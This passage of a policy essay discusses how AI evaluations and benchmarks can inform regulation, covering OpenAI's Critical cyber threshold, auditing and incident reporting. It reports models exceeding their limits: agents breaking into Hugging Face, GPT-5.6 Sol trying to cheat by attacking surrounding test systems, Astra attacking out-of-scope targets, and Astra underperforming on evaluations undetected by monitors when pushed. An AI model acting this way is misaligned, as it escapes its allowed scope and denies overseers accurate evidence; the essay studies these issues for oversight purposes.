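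The Code sets three standards that would suit any official test. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as run. The configuration error that gave agents extra access on AISI's Zero Energy range was a problem with internal validity. External validity means that the result carries over to the real world, which is doubtful for a test network with no one defending it. Reproducibility means that others get the same result with the same data, code and conditions. Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, so a regulator can't assume that a popular benchmark is externally valid.

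General benchmarks have a modest role in the Code. A company can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company must also foresee no new way for harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

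This is a sensible use of a benchmark, because the score is only one of several reasons for the conclusion. It works only if the best models still score well below the maximum. Two models with 88% on MMLU could differ greatly in how well they work as agents, so the requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks is essential. The exemption also rewards low scores, which gives developers some reason not to try very hard to score well.

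### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Large developers also set dangerous-capability thresholds of their own. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The highest level for cyber security is Critical, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
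- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither definition contains a number, so OpenAI has to judge when the evidence is sufficient. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It immediately moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

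On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, where a model writes attacks for known flaws | A perfect score | OpenAI suspected contamination, and the definition concerns unknown flaws |
| A new internal set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | Much more often successful than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two unknown flaws along the way | Few tasks, all in one program |
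| Attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, led by experts | Took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and rose from ordinary user to full administrator | Two targets, chosen by OpenAI |

The benchmarks alone could not have shown whether the model met the definition of "Critical". A perfect score on known flaws shows that a model is strong, but not the limit of its ability. With only 20 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points, too large for a precise cut-off. The attacks led by experts are the most convincing evidence, because the model did what the definition describes. But the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and the announcement describes two. OpenAI used its own judgement to conclude that these results were enough for "Critical".

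OpenAI's judgement that the model had reached Critical is fairly easy to believe, because it delayed parts of the model's development and limited what OpenAI could sell. A company might gain some publicity from announcing a uniquely powerful model, but AISI's results on its hardest range also support the conclusion. A finding that a model had not reached Critical would need much closer examination, because the company would benefit from it. A low score is likewise less informative than a high one when a law imposes duties on high scorers.

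OpenAI's two announcements are quite consistent with weighing the harm from missed dangers against the harm from false alarms. In August, a modest chance of danger was enough to justify precautions that mostly inconvenienced its own researchers. By September it was planning a release and had to consider its customers. It chose to limit the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and offer the rest of the model more widely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms could still interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but tasks running through OpenAI's API stop.

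The safeguards are part of the evidence too. In tests with requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would still have a 36% chance of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI adds other protections, such as separate programs that look for misuse, so the real chance should be lower. But whoever decides on the release needs to know how well the whole system withstands a persistent attacker, which a refusal rate for single requests doesn't measure.

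OpenAI took similar precautions in June 2025, when its models approached the framework's High level in biology. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, and Vanschoren notes that there are no common standards. One company's top level may not match another's, so a law that required safeguards "at the developer's highest threshold" would treat similar models differently.

### Who should check the developer's judgement

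Under these frameworks, a developer chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them, interprets the results and loses money if the model crosses the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this companies "grading their own homework" and points to the practice's poor record in other industries. Even without any dishonesty, people who have worked on a model for a year may see an ambiguous result as reassuring.

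For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra attacked targets outside its limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers who saw only OpenAI's tests would have had no reason to expect this.

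The system card also reports that when OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. This isn't evidence that the model does so on its own initiative. But if a model can hide an ability when asked, an evaluator can't treat a poor result as proof that the ability is missing, even after reading the model's written reasoning.

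One option is to have a government institute choose what to evaluate. AISI points out that state evaluators can bring in national security expertise that private testers lack. It uses general ability to choose which models to test, concentrating on those likely to match or surpass the best, and then tests them for particular dangers. This is reasonable for a small staff, though it would overlook a specialised model from an unknown company. AISI also has no regulation to enforce. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code admired its success in hiring from the leading AI companies, and urged the Commission to expand its own AI safety unit to 100 people.

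*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance that private auditors could provide. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more confidential information and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. This is a serious limitation for a legal threshold, because a developer that had trained its model to fail the tests would be deceiving auditors in this way.

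Auditors can also lose their independence, especially when the company they examine pays them. The same paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends that a non-profit body supervise the auditors under standards that the government approves, like the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

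Time and access often matter more than who employs the evaluator. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators must have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, although its question was narrower. The Code allows a developer to go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones, finds none, and allows for the extra uncertainty. This exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it could become the norm if nobody trains more.

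Evaluators could also work inside the company for months at a time. They would see how it trains and uses a model before release. This matters because a model like Astra can be dangerous while only the developer's own staff are using it. They could check whether the company ran tests that it didn't report. But evaluators who share an office with the developers and depend on them for access may come to adopt the developers' views. Rotating the evaluators and letting them publish without the company's approval would help reduce this risk.

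A workable division is for developers to run the widest range of tests, since they have the model first and know it best, and for outsiders to repeat the few used to decide whether the model needs restrictions. Officials should choose the cut-off, because it depends on how much harm the public will accept from each kind of mistake, and experts in testing have no special authority on that question.

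### How often to revise the tests

OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026 and announced its first at the Critical level on 1 September, so an annual review could have missed the whole change. Vanschoren wants expert groups to revise the safety benchmarks every six months, on the same schedule as the capability benchmarks, and wants the law to let them replace a test with a better kind of evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues likewise argue that policymakers need a way to change the measure as well as its threshold.

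A fixed schedule isn't enough, because a new scaffold or a larger computing budget can make a model more dangerous between assessments. The Code therefore requires a company to update its report on a model when the model gets new tools, more training or more running time, or after a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Its most capable models generally need an updated report at least every six months, even without such changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the useful suggestion that audits state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that those conclusions be withdrawn automatically when the conditions change.

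Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan. The experts who led the Code's drafting proposed reviewing its text only about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. It makes sense to keep the duties stable and revise the tests more often, so that a developer knows what will happen if its model turns out to be dangerous, even if it doesn't know exactly which tasks the tests will include.

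### What monitoring after release adds

Tests before release can only check for dangers that somebody has thought of. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines, partly because it doesn't require regulators to list every source of risk in advance. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They would start with a narrow definition of an incident and widen it as officials learn, because in other fields a broad definition has produced so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find.

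An incident-reporting system would help with small distilled agents, which no size-based trigger could cover. A hospital whose computers are broken into may know nothing about training compute, but it can report what happened, and several similar reports could lead investigators to the model.

The Code sets deadlines for a company's first report, counted from when it learns that its model was involved:

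| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These rules allow many more people to look for dangerous abilities than could work on any official test.

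Incident reports are incomplete because people often fail to file them even when the law requires it, as Bommasani and colleagues note from experience with vaccines. Somebody also has to read the reports. The US cyber security agency expects its compulsory reporting scheme to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although cyber incidents themselves probably cost far more. For the worst harms, such as the release of a biological weapon, a report comes too late to be of much use.

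Monitoring also corrects missed dangers much better than false alarms. Incidents may eventually reveal a dangerous model that officials wrongly left unrestricted, but when officials restrict a harmless model, the absence of incidents looks like proof that the restriction worked. A regulator that learned only from incidents would keep lowering its cut-off and never find out how many false alarms it was causing. It can reduce this bias by giving vetted testers full access to restricted models and recording what the testers can do with them. It should also count the legitimate tasks that the safeguards interrupt.

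### Suitable evidence for each decision

For the four jobs of a score set out at the start, the method leads to different evidence and different schedules:

| Decision | Mistake to worry about most | Suitable evidence | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** which models or developers a law applies to | Leaving out a dangerous model, as long as coverage only means reporting or testing | Training compute or research spending, with a power to add other models after incidents or tests | Yearly, and whenever a dangerous model turns up outside the law |
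| **Safeguards:** when to require restrictions, security measures or a delay | Missing a danger, though false alarms matter more as the restrictions get stricter | Tests of the particular ability with strong elicitation, attacks led by experts, tests of conduct and of the safeguards, and an outside check | Every six months, and after any major change to the model, its tools or its running time |
| **Ranking:** which models to examine first | Overlooking one of the strongest models, or a specialised one | A current capability index, with a short test in each risk area | As soon as the leading models' scores bunch together |
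| **Tracking:** how fast the whole field is moving | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the models | The same unsaturated tests, run the same way each time, with margins of error and incident reports | As seldom as possible, with the old and new tests running side by side for a while |
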